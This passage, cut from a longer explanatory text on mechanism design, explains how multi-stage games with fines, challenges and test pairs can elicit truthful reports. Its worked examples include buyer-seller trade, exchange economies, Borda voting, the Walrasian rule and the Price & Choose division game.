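Suppose a buyer values the good at 20 and reports 10. The seller gets 10 by keeping quiet, 18 by naming 14 and 21 by naming 20, so she names 20 and he ends up with −1. If he reports 14, she names 20 and he ends up with −3. If the buyer values the good at 14 and reports 10, naming 20 would cost the seller 6, because he would refuse to pay 15. She gets 18 by naming 14, so she names 14 and he ends up with −4. In each case the seller names the true value, and the buyer would have done better by telling the truth and getting 0. When the buyer is honest, any accusation leaves the seller with −6, so she lets the report stand.

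The fine must exceed 5 to deter the biggest lie. A buyer who values the good at *w* but reports *v* can buy it for (*v* + *w*)/2 after a correct accusation, so he gains (*w* − *v*)/2 before the fine. This gain is 2, 3 or 5 for the three possible lies. A fine of more than half the difference between the highest and lowest values therefore deters every lie.

This calculation assumes that the seller makes the most profitable accusation. If the buyer's value were 20 but she claimed it was only 14, he would pay 12 + 6 = 18 for the good and gain 2 by lying. A designer who doubts that the seller can tell 14 from 20 would need a fine above 8.

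The seller always names the true value here partly because of the numbers chosen. If the highest value were 17 instead of 20, the counter-offer after a report of 10 and an accusation of 17 would be 13.50. A buyer with a value of 14 would accept that, so the seller would do better by exaggerating. This does not harm the mechanism, because the exaggerated accusation works only when the buyer has lied.

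Adding a third value removes one safeguard. With two values and the coin toss, a carefully chosen fine could keep an honest buyer from overpaying out of fear of a false challenge. Here the fine has to be above 5, but a buyer whose value is 10 pays only 4 more if he reports 14. He would report 14 if he expected the seller to challenge every report of 10 and let 14 stand. He is protected only because subgame perfection rules out that expectation, since the seller would lose by carrying out the threat.

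### When both parties have something to report

Phase 2 matters if the seller also knows something that affects the price. Suppose her cost is either 2 or 6, both parties know which, and they want the price to be halfway between value and cost. With a value of 20 and a cost of 2, the price is 11, and each party gains 9.

In phase 1 the buyer reports his value. If he says 10 when it is 20, the seller can name 20, and he is offered the good for 15, as before. He accepts and gains 5 before any fine. In phase 2 the seller reports her cost. If she says 6 when it is 2, the buyer can name 2, and she must either sell for 4 or not sell. She sells and gains 2, and the buyer pays 4 instead of 13. If her cost really were 6, she would refuse to sell for 4, and the buyer would lose his gain from the trade.

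Both liars end up worse off than if they had been honest, even without a fine. An honest buyer gains 9 and a caught one gains 5, while an honest seller gains 9 and a caught one gains 2. With halfway prices and halfway counter-offers, no fine is necessary for any of the three values and two costs. The fine had to be above 5 in the previous example because the rule left an honest buyer with no gain, so he could lose only his own money. When the rule gives an agent a share of the gains from trade, the test can punish him by taking away part of that share. The fine needed therefore depends on how the designer divides the gains.

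### Which preferences the mechanism can elicit

*Price & Choose* (2022), a paper on a simpler two-player mechanism, describes the result as a proof that two players can implement any choice rule when payoffs are linear in money. That is slightly too strong, because the result needs two conditions on preferences.

One is that utilities are bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how much any outcome the mechanism uses can be worth to an agent. Moore and Repullo need this so that a single Δ can exceed all the minimums. The condition always holds if there are finitely many states. Suppose instead that the good could have any value, however high, and that the fine is 6. A buyer who values it at 30 and reports 10 would face a counter-offer of 20. He would pay 26, including the fine, and save 4 by lying. Any fixed fine fails in this way if the value is high enough.

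Maskin and Sjöström note that without a bound, the fine and the challenger's reward would have to depend on the two reports. In the example, the fine could be slightly more than half the difference between the announced value and the value the seller names. The buyer who values the good at 30 would then pay 20 plus a little over 10, which is slightly more than the honest price. Fines set this way are smaller for smaller lies.

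The other condition is that different types have different preferences. Suppose type φ₁ values every decision exactly 3 more than type θ₁ does. The extra 3 cancels when one decision's value is subtracted from another's, so the two ends of the combined inequality are equal and no number lies between them. No test pair exists, because an agent of either type would make the same choice from any set of options. Maskin and Moore make the general point that if all the agents have the same preferences in two states, no game, however many stages it has, can produce different equilibrium outcomes in them.

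This excludes some facts that people would like to write contracts about. One is money already spent, since a sunk cost lowers a supplier's payoff by the same amount whatever happens next. Maskin and Tirole give another example, a widget that comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he shirked, when nobody cares about the colour. A contract that could refer to colour would reward effort perfectly. If it cannot, no mechanism can get the parties to reveal the colour afterwards, because it affects nobody's choices.

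Another of their examples shows how this can destroy incentives. A contract cannot describe the two final options in advance. Net of the cost of effort, they are worth 1 and 4 to an agent who has worked, and 2 and 5 to one who has shirked. The other party's payoffs also differ between the two cases only by a constant. The ideal contract would give the agent 4 if he worked and 2 if he shirked. But any mechanism must treat the two cases alike, so he always gets 1 more by shirking, and he shirks. In the buyer-seller example, the seller's investment can be rewarded because it raises the good's quality, which changes what the buyer would choose. If quality made only a small difference to the buyer, the condition would still hold, but he would have little to lose by choosing wrongly, as in the 10/14 game.

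According to *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), a dynamic mechanism can implement almost any choice function if monetary transfers are allowed. But the general question of which rules two agents can implement in subgame-perfect equilibrium remains open.

### Finding the money

The agents must be able to pay. Moore and Repullo require every outcome in the mechanism, including those that nobody expects to reach, to be feasible in every state, and they list bankruptcy among the possible obstacles. In the 10/14/20 example with a fine of 6, if the seller catches the buyer reporting 14 for a good worth 20, the buyer owes 17 + 6 = 23, while an honest buyer owes only 20. The seller must be able to pay 6 if a challenge fails. If the buyer can never pay more than the good is worth to him, the mechanism cannot make a lie leave him worse off than honesty, because his payoff cannot fall below the 0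 that he gets for honesty.

Limited liability therefore causes the most trouble for rules that already leave an agent with as little as possible. Maskin and Tirole consider this case in a more general result that does not rely on large fines, and conclude that the parties can still come arbitrarily close to the outcome they want.

With two agents, a third party must also be willing to receive 2Δ after a failed challenge. The agents cannot pay their fines to each other, because the payments would cancel out. In the example with a fine of 6, a buyer who had reported 10 for a good worth 14 could then refuse any counter-offer and end up with 0, which is better than the −4 he gets by buying at 12. The seller would get nothing from a challenge, whichever value she named, and 10 from keeping quiet, so she would not challenge him.

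In both Moore and Repullo's version and Maskin and Tirole's, the outsider may receive money but never has to add any of his own. In Maskin and Tirole's version, the accused pays his penalty directly to the challenger, who pays twice that amount to the outsider if the challenge fails. Each agent still loses one penalty after a failed challenge, but the outsider never has to hold money that he might later owe to one of them.

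Sometimes the agents don't need a third party to take the fines. In the example, the seller could keep the buyer's fine of 6 after a refusal and pay no fine herself. A false challenge would then bring her 6, less than the 10 or more she gets by letting an honest report stand, so losing the sale is enough to deter her. This works only if the fine is below 10. With a fine of 12, she would challenge honest buyers, so a third party would have to take the money.

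With three or more agents, the 2Δ can go to an agent who is neither the accused nor the challenger. That agent has no move in that phase, so he cannot trigger a false challenge. Moore and Repullo call the mechanism balanced if the agents' net payments exactly cover the cost of the decision. With two agents, it is balanced in equilibrium, where nobody pays a fine, but not after a false challenge. With three or more, it is balanced after every possible sequence of moves.

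The third agent, however, has a reason to arrange a false challenge. It costs the challenger about Δ and brings the third agent 2Δ, so with a large fine both could profit at the expense of an honest colleague. The mechanism assumes that they make no such deal and that the parties do not agree to cancel the fines once they are due. The later debate over renegotiation is mainly about the second assumption.

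### Who has to know what

So far, both agents have known each other's types. With more than two agents, Moore and Repullo show that each agent's type need only be known to one other agent, who acts as his challenger. They call this "a strong and surprising result". For example, if a hundred households must decide on a road, each household's value for the road need only be known to one other household, rather than to all 99. Household 2 could challenge household 1, household 3 could challenge household 2, and so on, with household 1 challenging household 100.

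The size of the fine makes this possible. A challenger who does not know the other households' types cannot work out what the choice rule will give her. But Δ is larger than any difference between the outcomes that the rule and the tests could produce, so she knows that a justified challenge will leave her better off and a false one will not, whatever the others' types. Household 1 also knows that telling the truth is better than being caught, whatever the others report. It does not need to know their types, only that its challenger knows household 1's type.

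This saving makes each household's honesty depend on a single challenger. If she is mistaken about her neighbour's type, or unwilling to accuse him, no one else in that phase can correct the report. She must also know his type precisely enough to avoid an accusation he will refute. The large fine that makes other people's types irrelevant to her also makes her mistakes expensive.

Transferable utility is convenient but not essential. Moore and Repullo say that, roughly, the designer must be able to reward one agent adequately by penalizing another enough. This requires outcomes more extreme than any the choice rule would select. Money provides such outcomes easily. Where agents cannot make large payments, the designer has to look for extreme outcomes among the decisions themselves.

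## Which outcomes can be secured in general, and the mechanism that secures them

The designer cannot always add the same fine to both options of a test and rely on it to leave the agent's choice unchanged. Voters who choose a candidate do not usually pay each other fines, and traders may value one good differently depending on how much they have of another. Moore and Repullo therefore also study preferences of any form. They find that a choice rule can be implemented only if the designer can connect every wrong outcome to a test pair.

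### A chain that ends in a test

Suppose outcome *a* is right in state θ and wrong in state φ. If the truth is φ but the agents behave as if it were θ, somebody must have a reason to object. Condition C requires a finite chain of outcomes that starts at *a* and ends with a test pair, *x* and *y*:

*a* = *a*₀ → *a*₁ → … → *a*ₖ = *x* → *y*

Each link has one agent responsible for it, and two things must hold.

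- In state θ, the agent responsible for a link likes the outcome before it at least as much as the outcome after it.
- In state φ, the agent responsible for the last link strictly prefers *y* to *x*.

Such a chain must exist for every pair of states and every outcome that is right in one and wrong in the other, and the chains must all be shorter than some fixed length.

The 10/14 game contains a chain of this kind, which runs from trade at 10 to the refused counter-offer and then to the accepted one. The seller provides the first link because, when the good is worth 10, she prefers trade at 10 to a challenge that the buyer will refuse. The buyer provides the second because his ranking of the refused and accepted counter-offers depends on what the good is worth. Maskin monotonicity is stricter because it requires *x* to be *a* itself, so the disputed outcome must fall in somebody's ranking.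 Condition C allows the change in preferences to concern two outcomes other than *a*.

Any rule that a stage mechanism fully implements must have such chains. In state θ the mechanism has an equilibrium that leads to *a*, but the same strategies cannot be an equilibrium in state φ, where the rule does not select *a*. Suppose one agent changes only his first move and everyone otherwise follows these strategies. In state θ he likes the resulting outcome no better than *a*, since otherwise he would have made the change.

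When the state changes to φ, all of these outcomes may still be equilibrium outcomes from their respective points onwards. In that case, some agent must strictly prefer one of them to *a*, because otherwise *a* would remain an equilibrium outcome. That outcome and *a* form a test pair, and the chain is complete. If instead some point leads to an outcome *a*₁ that is no longer an equilibrium outcome there, the agent who could reach that point is responsible for a link from *a* to *a*₁. The argument then repeats with *a*₁ in place of *a*, one stage further into the game. The mechanism has a finite number of stages, so the argument must end at a test pair.

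### Two goods and two states

The exchange economy that opens Moore and Repullo's paper has two agents, two goods and two states. In state C both agents have Cobb-Douglas preferences, so more of one good can make up for less of the other. In state L both have Leontief preferences, so the goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Moore and Repullo draw the example as a diagram, and the numbers below have the same structure. There are 12 units of each good. An agent who has *m* units of one and *n* of the other gets a payoff of *m* × *n* in state C and the smaller of *m* and *n* in state L.

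| Allocation | Agent 1 has | Agent 2 has | Payoffs in state C | Payoffs in state L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(C), right in state C | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 | 64, 16 | 8, 4 |
| *f*(L), right in state L | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 36, 36 | 6, 6 |
| *x* | 11 and 4 | 1 and 8 | 44, 8 | 4, 1 |
| *y* | 5 and 5 | 7 and 7 | 25, 49 | 5, 7 |

No one-round mechanism can implement this rule, because *f*(C) does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes from C to L. If agent 1 likes a bundle no better than 8 units of each good in state C, the product of its two quantities is at most 64. The bundle therefore contains at most 8 units of whichever good it has less of, so he likes it no better in state L either. The same argument applies to agent 2 with 4 units of each good.

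A game in three steps succeeds.

1. Agent 1 announces L, in which case they get *f*(L) and the game ends, or he announces C.
2. If he announces C, agent 2 can agree, in which case they get *f*(C), or she can challenge him.
3. If she challenges him, agent 1 chooses between *x* and *y*.

Agent 1 prefers *f*(C) in both states, so he would like to announce C in both. But in state L he would answer a challenge by choosing *y*, which gives him 5 instead of 4. Agent 2 would then get 7 instead of 4, so she would challenge a report of C. He anticipates this and announces L, which gives him 6. In state C he would answer a challenge by choosing *x*, which would give agent 2 8 instead of 16, so she does not challenge his report of C.

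The chain is *f*(C) → *x* → *y*, with agent 2 responsible for the link to *x* and agent 1 for the link to *y*. But the game also relies on two preferences in state L that Condition C does not require. Agent 2 prefers *y* to *f*(C), which gives her a reason to expose the lie, and agent 1 prefers *f*(L) to *y*, which makes the lie unprofitable. Where a chain lacks these preferences, the designer has to reward the objector in some other way.

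### What a divisible private good contributes

Moore and Repullo show that such chains exist, and are short, in what they call economic environments. These have at least one good, such as money, that everybody wants more of and that the designer can freely divide and move between the agents. Moore and Repullo also make four assumptions.

- Every right outcome leaves each agent with some of the good.
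- For every right outcome *a* there is an efficient outcome, *b*, that leaves everyone with some of the good and that at least one agent likes no better than *a*. Efficient means that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- If two states differ, some agent ranks two outcomes one way in one state and the opposite way in the other, and both outcomes leave everyone with some of the good.
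- Each agent has a favourite outcome.

Suppose again that *a* is right in θ and wrong in φ. If *a* belongs to a test pair, a single link from *a* to *y* is enough. Otherwise, the designer takes a test pair (*x*, *y*) from elsewhere. As long as one agent likes *x* no better than *a* in state θ, that agent can be responsible for a link from *a* to *x*, and the chain is *a* → *x* → *y*. The private good makes this easy to arrange, because an agent who has to give up some of it in *x* will usually like *x* less. In the mechanism with transferable utility, the challenger's fine has this effect.

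The one difficult case is when, for every test pair, all the agents strictly prefer *x* to *a* in state θ. No one can then be responsible for a link from *a* to *x*, so the designer has to insert the efficient outcome *b*. Some agent likes *b* no better than *a*, so he can be responsible for a link from *a* to *b*. He would gain from a move from *b* to *x*, and because *b* is efficient, someone else must lose. That other agent can be responsible for a link from *b* to *x*, and the chain is *a* → *b* → *x* → *y*. No chain needs to be longer, so the general mechanism needs at most three stages, counting the opening reports.

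With more general preferences, the designer can also elicit some facts that they cannot elicit under transferable utility, such as how much money an agent has already lost. Most people are less willing to gamble when they are poorer. Moore and Repullo use this in an example where two partners want to share a risky project's returns, which only they can observe.

Suppose a partner values her wealth by its logarithm and may have 10 or 20 left. The designer asks her either to pay 1 or to toss a coin that wins or loses her 5. If she has 10, the coin toss is worth the same to her as 8.66 for sure, so she pays 1 and keeps 9. If she has 20, the coin toss is worth the same as 19.36 for sure, so she prefers it to paying 1 and keeping 19. Her choice reveals her wealth, although in either case a mistake would cost her only about a third of a unit.

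### The general mechanism, step by step

For three or more agents, Moore and Repullo construct one mechanism that works for any rule with suitable chains. The designer first picks a set of outcomes, *B*, from which an agent may sometimes choose freely. Condition C+ adds four requirements to Condition C: *B* contains every outcome in the chains, each agent has a favourite in *B* in every state, no two agents share a favourite, and no outcome in a chain is anybody's favourite. Economic environments satisfy these requirements automatically, because an agent's favourite gives him all of the private good, while the outcomes in the chains leave everyone with some of it.

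In the opening stage, every agent names a state, an outcome that is right in that state, and a whole number.

1. If all name the same state and the same outcome, they get that outcome.
2. If all but one agree on a state θ and an outcome *a*, they still get *a*, unless the dissenter names a state φ in which *a* is wrong and he is the agent responsible for the first link of the chain from *a*. In that case testing begins.
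3. In every other case, the agent with the highest number chooses any outcome in *B*.

The mechanism has one testing stage for each outcome in the chain after *a*, up to and including *x*. In each stage, every agent either raises a flag or names a whole number, which can be zero.

1. If all or all but one raise their flags, the agent responsible for the link that led to this stage chooses any outcome in *B*.
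2. If all or all but one name zero, the agent responsible for the next link decides what happens. If he has named zero, they get the outcome that belongs to this stage. If he has not, they move on to the next stage, or they get *y* if this was the last one.
3. In every other case, the agent with the highest number chooses any outcome in *B*.

Suppose the exchange economy also has a third trader, who brings one unit of each good and keeps it in all four allocations. The chain *f*(C) → *x* → *y* then has a single testing stage. Suppose that the state is L but all three agents report C. Agent 2 can dissent by reporting L. If all three then named zero, they would get *x*. But agent 1 prefers *y* to *x* in state L and can get *y* by naming a positive number, so it is not an equilibrium for all three to name zero. It is an equilibrium for all three to raise flags, because two flags are enough and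 nobody can change the result alone. Agent 2 then chooses the outcome and takes everything. She therefore gains by dissenting, so the unanimous false report is not an equilibrium.

Now suppose the state really is C and agent 2 dissents anyway. Agent 1 prefers *x* to *y*, so this time "all name zero" is an equilibrium of the testing stage. Agent 2 then gets 8 instead of 16, which deters her from dissenting.

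The same reasoning applies to longer chains, working backward from the last stage. If the dissenter is right, the agents cannot all name zero at the last stage, so they raise their flags, and the agent responsible for the link before that stage gets his favourite outcome. He will therefore not accept anything less one stage earlier, so the agents cannot all name zero there either. The argument repeats back to the first testing stage, where the dissenter gets his favourite outcome.

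The integers rule out equilibria in which the agents disagree. If they disagree widely, at most one agent gets to choose the outcome, and each of the others would do better by naming a higher integer. If only one agent dissents, one of the others can widen the disagreement and choose the outcome by naming the highest integer. In equilibrium, the agents therefore all name the same outcome, and it is right in the true state. They may agree on a false state, but only one in which that outcome is also right.

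When a rule accepts several outcomes in one state, full implementation means that the equilibria produce all of these outcomes and no others. The agents still have to agree on which acceptable outcome to name, and Ogaku (2025) notes in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* that the mechanism does not help them coordinate.

### Exact conditions for three or more agents

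Condition C is necessary and C+ is sufficient, but many voting rules fall between the two. A winning candidate is often some voter's favourite, which C+ forbids for outcomes in the chains. Abreu and Sen (1990), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation: A Necessary and Almost Sufficient Condition*, narrowed the gap with Condition α. It requires a chain as in Condition C, and also that, in state φ, no agent responsible for a link has the outcome before it as his favourite, because an agent who already has his favourite would never move away from it. It also places a technical requirement on the last link. Condition α is necessary, and with three or more agents it is sufficient together with no veto power, the extra condition Maskin used. If every chain has only one link, Condition α reduces to Maskin monotonicity.

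*Subgame Perfect Implementation: A Full Characterization* (Vartiainen 2007) closed the remaining gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions for three or more agents. One of its examples applies the Borda rule to three voters and five candidates. Under this rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below her, and the candidate with the most points wins.

| | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Borda winner |
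|---|---|---|---|
| State θ | a, b, c, d, e | e, c, b, a, d | a, with 9 points against 8 for b |
| State φ | a, b, c, d, e | b, c, e, a, d | b, with 10 points against 9 for a |

Candidate a does not fall in anyone's ranking from state θ to state φ, yet she loses in φ, so the rule is not monotonic. It also violates no veto power, because two of the three voters rank her top in φ. Abreu and Sen's sufficient condition therefore does not apply. But there is a chain, a → d → e → b. In θ, voter 3 prefers a to d, voter 1 prefers d to e, and voter 3 prefers e to b, while in φ voter 3 prefers b to e. A stage mechanism can therefore implement the rule without money, by using the possible election of d or e as the test.

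Vartiainen's theorem replaces no veto power with two weaker requirements. The first is unanimity, which requires the rule to accept any outcome that is every agent's favourite among those the mechanism can produce. The second strengthens Condition α for cases in which only one agent has any reason to move away from *a* in state φ. If the best outcome he can reach is also a favourite of everyone else, nobody will stop him, so it becomes an equilibrium outcome and the rule must accept it. Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient. When nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes, this strengthening is redundant, and unanimity and Condition α without its technical part are enough.

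If the mechanism can also use lotteries and all rankings are strict, Vartiainen reports a still simpler test. Whenever *a* is right in θ and wrong in φ, at least one agent must rank some outcome below *a* in θ and that same outcome above *a* in φ. The Borda rule can fail this test in an election with five voters and three candidates. In both states, three voters rank *a* first and two rank her last, so no voter moves another candidate from below *a* to above her. In θ, one of the three ranks *b* second and two rank *c* second, while the other two voters split their first places between *b* and *c*. Candidate *a* wins with 6 points, against 5 for *c* and 4 for *b*. In φ, the three all rank *b* second and the other two both rank *b* first, so *b* wins with 7 points to 6 for *a*.

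The three voters who rank a first have no reason to object in state φ. The two who rank her last would have objected in state θ as well, if that could have changed the outcome. So no mechanism can remove a in one state and keep her in the other. According to Vartiainen, every voting rule that awards points by rank fails in this way. A plurality vote with a runoff can avoid this failure, and here it would elect a in both states because she has a majority.

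### Why two agents need a bad outcome

When there are only two agents and they disagree, the designer cannot tell who is accusing whom, a problem that also arises in one-round mechanisms. Moore and Repullo therefore strengthen their condition for this case. Condition C++ requires an outcome *z* that each agent likes strictly less than every outcome in the chains and no more than their own favourite in *B*. If the agents name different outcomes in the opening stage, they get *z*.

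An agent who wants to object must then name the same outcome as the other agent but add a positive number, while the other names zero. He then names the state he believes is true. If the outcome is wrong in that state and he is responsible for the first link of the chain, testing begins. In the testing stages, the agents also get *z* if only one of them raises a flag, so neither wants to lower his flag alone.

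In the exchange economy, *z* could mean throwing all the goods away, provided that the agents can do so and that the right outcomes always leave each agent with some minimum amount. In Moore and Repullo's example of a production contract, *z* is an order so large that both firms lose by it. For the two partners in the risky project, it is a gamble risky enough to make both worse off. In the mechanisms with transferable utility, the fines paid to a third party had the same effect.

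A rule that accepts several outcomes is harder to implement with two agents than with three. If *a* and *a*′ are both acceptable, there is an unwanted equilibrium in which each agent names one of them at random and they get *z* whenever their choices differ. Moore and Repullo suggest a partial remedy, a lottery before the game that selects one of the acceptable outcomes for each state.

Both agents must also strictly prefer the right outcomes to *z*. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Two agents who care only about expected money divide a dollar, and the rule accepts every division that wastes nothing, including those that give one agent everything. Full implementation would require one equilibrium in which agent 1 gets the dollar and another in which agent 2 gets it. In each of these equilibria, the favoured agent's strategy leaves the other with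 nothing, whatever the other does.

If each agent follows the strategy from the equilibrium that favours that agent, both get nothing and the dollar is wasted. Neither can gain by deviating, so this is also an equilibrium. It remains subgame-perfect if any deviation leads to the equilibrium in which the deviator gets nothing. Vartiainen, by contrast, reports that a stage mechanism can implement any bargaining rule that gives both agents strictly more than they would get without agreement.

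For two agents, the necessary and sufficient condition for implementation in subgame perfect equilibrium is still unknown. Condition C++ is sufficient but not necessary, since the compromise rule in *Compromise by "multimatum"* violates it but can be implemented by a short game. Miyagawa (2002), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, had already found four-stage games that implement a large class of two-person bargaining rules.

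### The Walrasian rule as a test case

Economists have long wanted to implement the Walrasian rule, which selects the outcomes of a competitive market. Each agent starts with some goods, and an allocation is Walrasian if there are prices at which every agent's bundle is the best they could afford by selling those goods. The rule is not monotonic, because it depends on how people rank bundles larger than the whole economy could supply. Moore and Repullo state that stage mechanisms can implement it for three or more agents, and for two if they can throw goods away, as long as preferences are continuous, convex and increasing in every good.

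Bochet's *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence* (2003) showed that these assumptions are not enough. The numbers in its counterexample are clearest in a later version, *Implementation of the Walrasian correspondence* (2007). Two agents each start with 2 units of each of two goods, so the economy contains 4 units of each good. Agent 2 always values a unit of good 1 twice as much as a unit of good 2. In one state, agent 1 values all units equally. In the other, he values any unit of good 2 beyond the fourth only a third as much as the other units.

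Suppose the price of good 1 is twice that of good 2. Agent 1 can then sell one unit of good 1 for two units of good 2, which leaves him with 1 unit of good 1 and 4 of good 2, and agent 2 with 3 and 0. If agent 1 values extra units of good 2 at a third of a unit of good 1, he wants to stop there, because he would have to give up half a unit of good 1 for each. Agent 2 doesn't want to trade further either, so the allocation is Walrasian. If agent 1 values all units of both goods equally, he wants to sell his last unit of good 1 as well and have 6 units of good 2. Only 4 exist, so the allocation is not Walrasian in that state.

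But the two versions of agent 1 differ only in how they rank bundles with more than 4 units of good 2, which the economy cannot supply, so there is no test pair. Agent 1 also has a reason to hide the truth when he values all units equally, because the only Walrasian allocation then gives him 4 units of good 2 and nothing else, for a payoff of 4 instead of 5.

The positive and negative results are consistent once all the assumptions are stated. Moore and Repullo claim that every exchange economy is an economic environment, but their definition of an economic environment assumes that any two states differ in somebody's ranking of feasible outcomes. Bochet's example violates this assumption, and the assumptions they list about preferences do not imply it, so their claim about exchange economies is too strong as stated.

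Bochet instead proposes assuming that preferences are smooth, without kinks like the one at the fourth unit. If an allocation is Walrasian in one state but not in another, preferences in the two states must then also differ over feasible bundles close to it, and those bundles supply a test pair. Two states may still differ only in how people rank infeasible bundles, but that difference never affects which allocations are Walrasian, so the designer doesn't need to detect it.

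Bochet also built a mechanism for this rule, with at least three agents, who name prices and allocations instead of whole sets of preferences. If they all agree and the allocation gives everyone some of every good, they trade as agreed. If it leaves somebody without a good, one agent, the challenger, may offer another the chance to trade at a new price. If the original allocation was Walrasian, the second agent can gain at a different price because his preferences are smooth, so he trades and the challenger ends up with nothing. If it was not Walrasian, because the second agent wanted more of a good than exists, there is a new price at which he prefers to keep his bundle, and the challenger gets a reward.

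### The trouble with integers

The most common complaint about the general mechanism is that its contest over the highest number removes unwanted equilibria only because the contest has no equilibrium. Each agent wants to name a higher number than the others, and there is no highest number. Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, point out that best replies need not exist in such games. The theory therefore does not predict what real people would do if they ended up in the contest, which matters to a designer who expects some disagreement.

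In the exchange economy with three traders, agents 1 and 3 have to raise their flags after a justified objection, although this gives agent 2 everything. This is an equilibrium because neither can prevent it alone, but naming a large number would never leave either of them worse off, and it would win him everything if the other named zero. Raising flags is also an equilibrium after a false objection, where it would give the false accuser everything. Agent 2 is honest in state C only because she expects everyone to name zero. If she expected flags, she would dissent, and one of the others would then do better by starting a contest over numbers, so no equilibrium of the whole game contains that expectation. The mechanism still meets the definition of full implementation, because the equilibrium in which everyone would name zero exists and gives the right outcome, but nothing in the rules leads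 the traders to expect zeros rather than flags.

Moore and Repullo concede most of this, calling the agents' strategy sets "unconvincingly rich" and saying that they present such mechanisms "to demonstrate what is possible, not what is realistic". Vartiainen notes the usual defence, that a result about all possible rules needs an abstract mechanism. The games for the 10/14 good and for the two-state exchange economy use no integers or flags, and the agents move in turn. In Bochet's mechanism, the agents name orderings of themselves instead of numbers, which makes that part of the message finite. Glazer and Perry's *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction* (1996) avoids the contest with finite games in which the agents move in turn, but the designer must accept getting the right outcome with a probability close to one rather than with certainty.

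## Stage mechanisms without fines

Most of the two-agent mechanisms described so far rely on an outcome that hurts both agents, such as fines paid to an outsider or goods thrown away. Some pairs have no such outcome available. Divorcing parents may not want a court to keep their money, and two parties in a coalition cannot settle a policy by paying each other. Each of these cases has a short game in which every equilibrium gives the intended outcome, but the designer has much less choice over what that outcome is.

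### Posting prices and choosing

The game in *Price & Choose* is for two agents who know each other's preferences and can pay each other.

1. One agent, the proposer, posts a price for each option. Prices can be negative, and together they must add up to zero.
2. The other agent, the chooser, picks an option and pays the proposer its price. If the price is negative, the proposer pays the chooser.

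Whatever they do, all the money stays between them. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, illustrate the game with two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, who have inherited a firm. An arbitrator has to approve their decision but does not know their preferences. Suppose they can keep the firm or sell it, with these values:

| | Keep | Sell |
|---|---|---|
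| Sophia | 12 | 2 |
| Victoria | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

Keeping the firm is efficient, but Victoria would rather sell. Sophia posts the prices. If she charges Victoria *p* for keeping the firm, she must charge −*p* for selling it. Victoria then gets 4 − *p* by keeping and 8 + *p* by selling, so she agrees to keep the firm only if *p* is −2 or lower. Sophia therefore has to pay her at least 2, and pays exactly that. Sophia ends up with 10 and Victoria with 6.

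Selling would also leave Victoria with 6, so she is indifferent at these prices. But she cannot sell in equilibrium, because Sophia would then end up with 4 and could do better by offering 2.01 for keeping, which would make Victoria strictly prefer to keep.

The argument works for any number of options. In equilibrium, the chooser must be indifferent between all of them. If he liked some option less than the one he picks, the proposer could cut the price of the unwanted option, which costs her nothing, and use the room to raise the price of the one he picks. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the proposer's and the chooser's values, and Avg₂ for the chooser's average value over all the options. Because the prices add up to zero, only one list makes him indifferent:

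*p*(*a*) = *u*₂(*a*) − Avg₂.

If he picks option *a*, the proposer then gets

*u*₁(*a*) + *p*(*a*) = *u*₁(*a*) + *u*₂(*a*) − Avg₂.

She wants him to pick the efficient option, the one with the highest total value. If he picked any other, she could lower the efficient option's price slightly and he would switch, so every equilibrium is efficient.

This last step is similar in one way to the integer contests of the general mechanism. If Victoria always broke ties against Sophia, Sophia would have no best price, because paying 2.001 is better than paying 2.01, and paying 2.0001 is better still. So no equilibrium has Victoria breaking ties that way, for the same reason that nobody can name the highest number. This hardly matters in practice, since Sophia loses only a cent by settling for 2.01.

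The game also works with more than two agents. Each agent posts prices for the next, the last one chooses an option, and each then pays the agent before. The guarantee is weaker if the agents do not value money one for one but their value for money is still separate from their value for the options. In that case, no option other than the chosen one would make one agent better off without making the other worse off.

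### How the order of moves divides the gains

The chooser always gets the average of her values, and the proposer gets the rest of the total. If Victoria posted the prices, she would charge Sophia 5 for keeping the firm and offer her 5 for selling it. Sophia would get 7 and Victoria 9. Each sister is 3 better off as the proposer than as the chooser, because the total of 16 exceeds the sum of their averages, 7 and 6, by 3.

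The sisters can bid for the role, with the winner paying her bid to the other. Both would bid 1.5, because the winner then gains 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the loser receives 1.5. Whoever wins, Sophia ends up with 8.5 and Victoria with 7.5.

Funaki and colleagues let the chooser reject the whole price list and take any option for free. If Sophia proposes, Victoria could reject her prices and sell, which is worth 8 to Victoria, so Sophia has to pay her 4 to keep the firm. Both end up with 8. If Victoria proposes, Sophia could reject and keep the firm, so Sophia gets 12 and Victoria 4. The chooser now has the advantage instead of the proposer. Averaged over the two orders, Sophia gets 10 and Victoria 6. These are their Shapley values, a standard solution in cooperative game theory that gives each person what she adds to the total, averaged over all the orders in which people could join.

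In the original game, the division also depends on options that nobody wants. Suppose the list included closing the firm, which is worth 0 to both sisters. They would still keep the firm, but Victoria's average would fall from 6 to 4, and Sophia, as the proposer, would get 12 instead of 10. Whoever writes the list can therefore move money between the agents. The dependence on unwanted options is also why the outcome fails Maskin monotonicity. In an example from *Price & Choose*, two agents both value three options at 1, 0 and −1, and the chooser pays 1 for the best one. If the middle option becomes worth −2 to him, he has to pay 5/3 for the same choice, although the old deal has not fallen in either agent's ranking.

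### A chooser who bears a grudge

At the equilibrium prices, Victoria could sell the firm and take 6 away from Sophia without losing anything herself. In the 10/14 game, by contrast, a buyer caught lying had to give up at least a little to get revenge.

*Price & Choose* examines how much harm can result when agents optimize only approximately. The chooser may pick any option within a small amount, ε, of his best, and he picks whichever of these is worst for the proposer. The proposer expects this and also optimizes only to within ε. If there is a single efficient option and ε is small enough, the agents still choose that option in every equilibrium.

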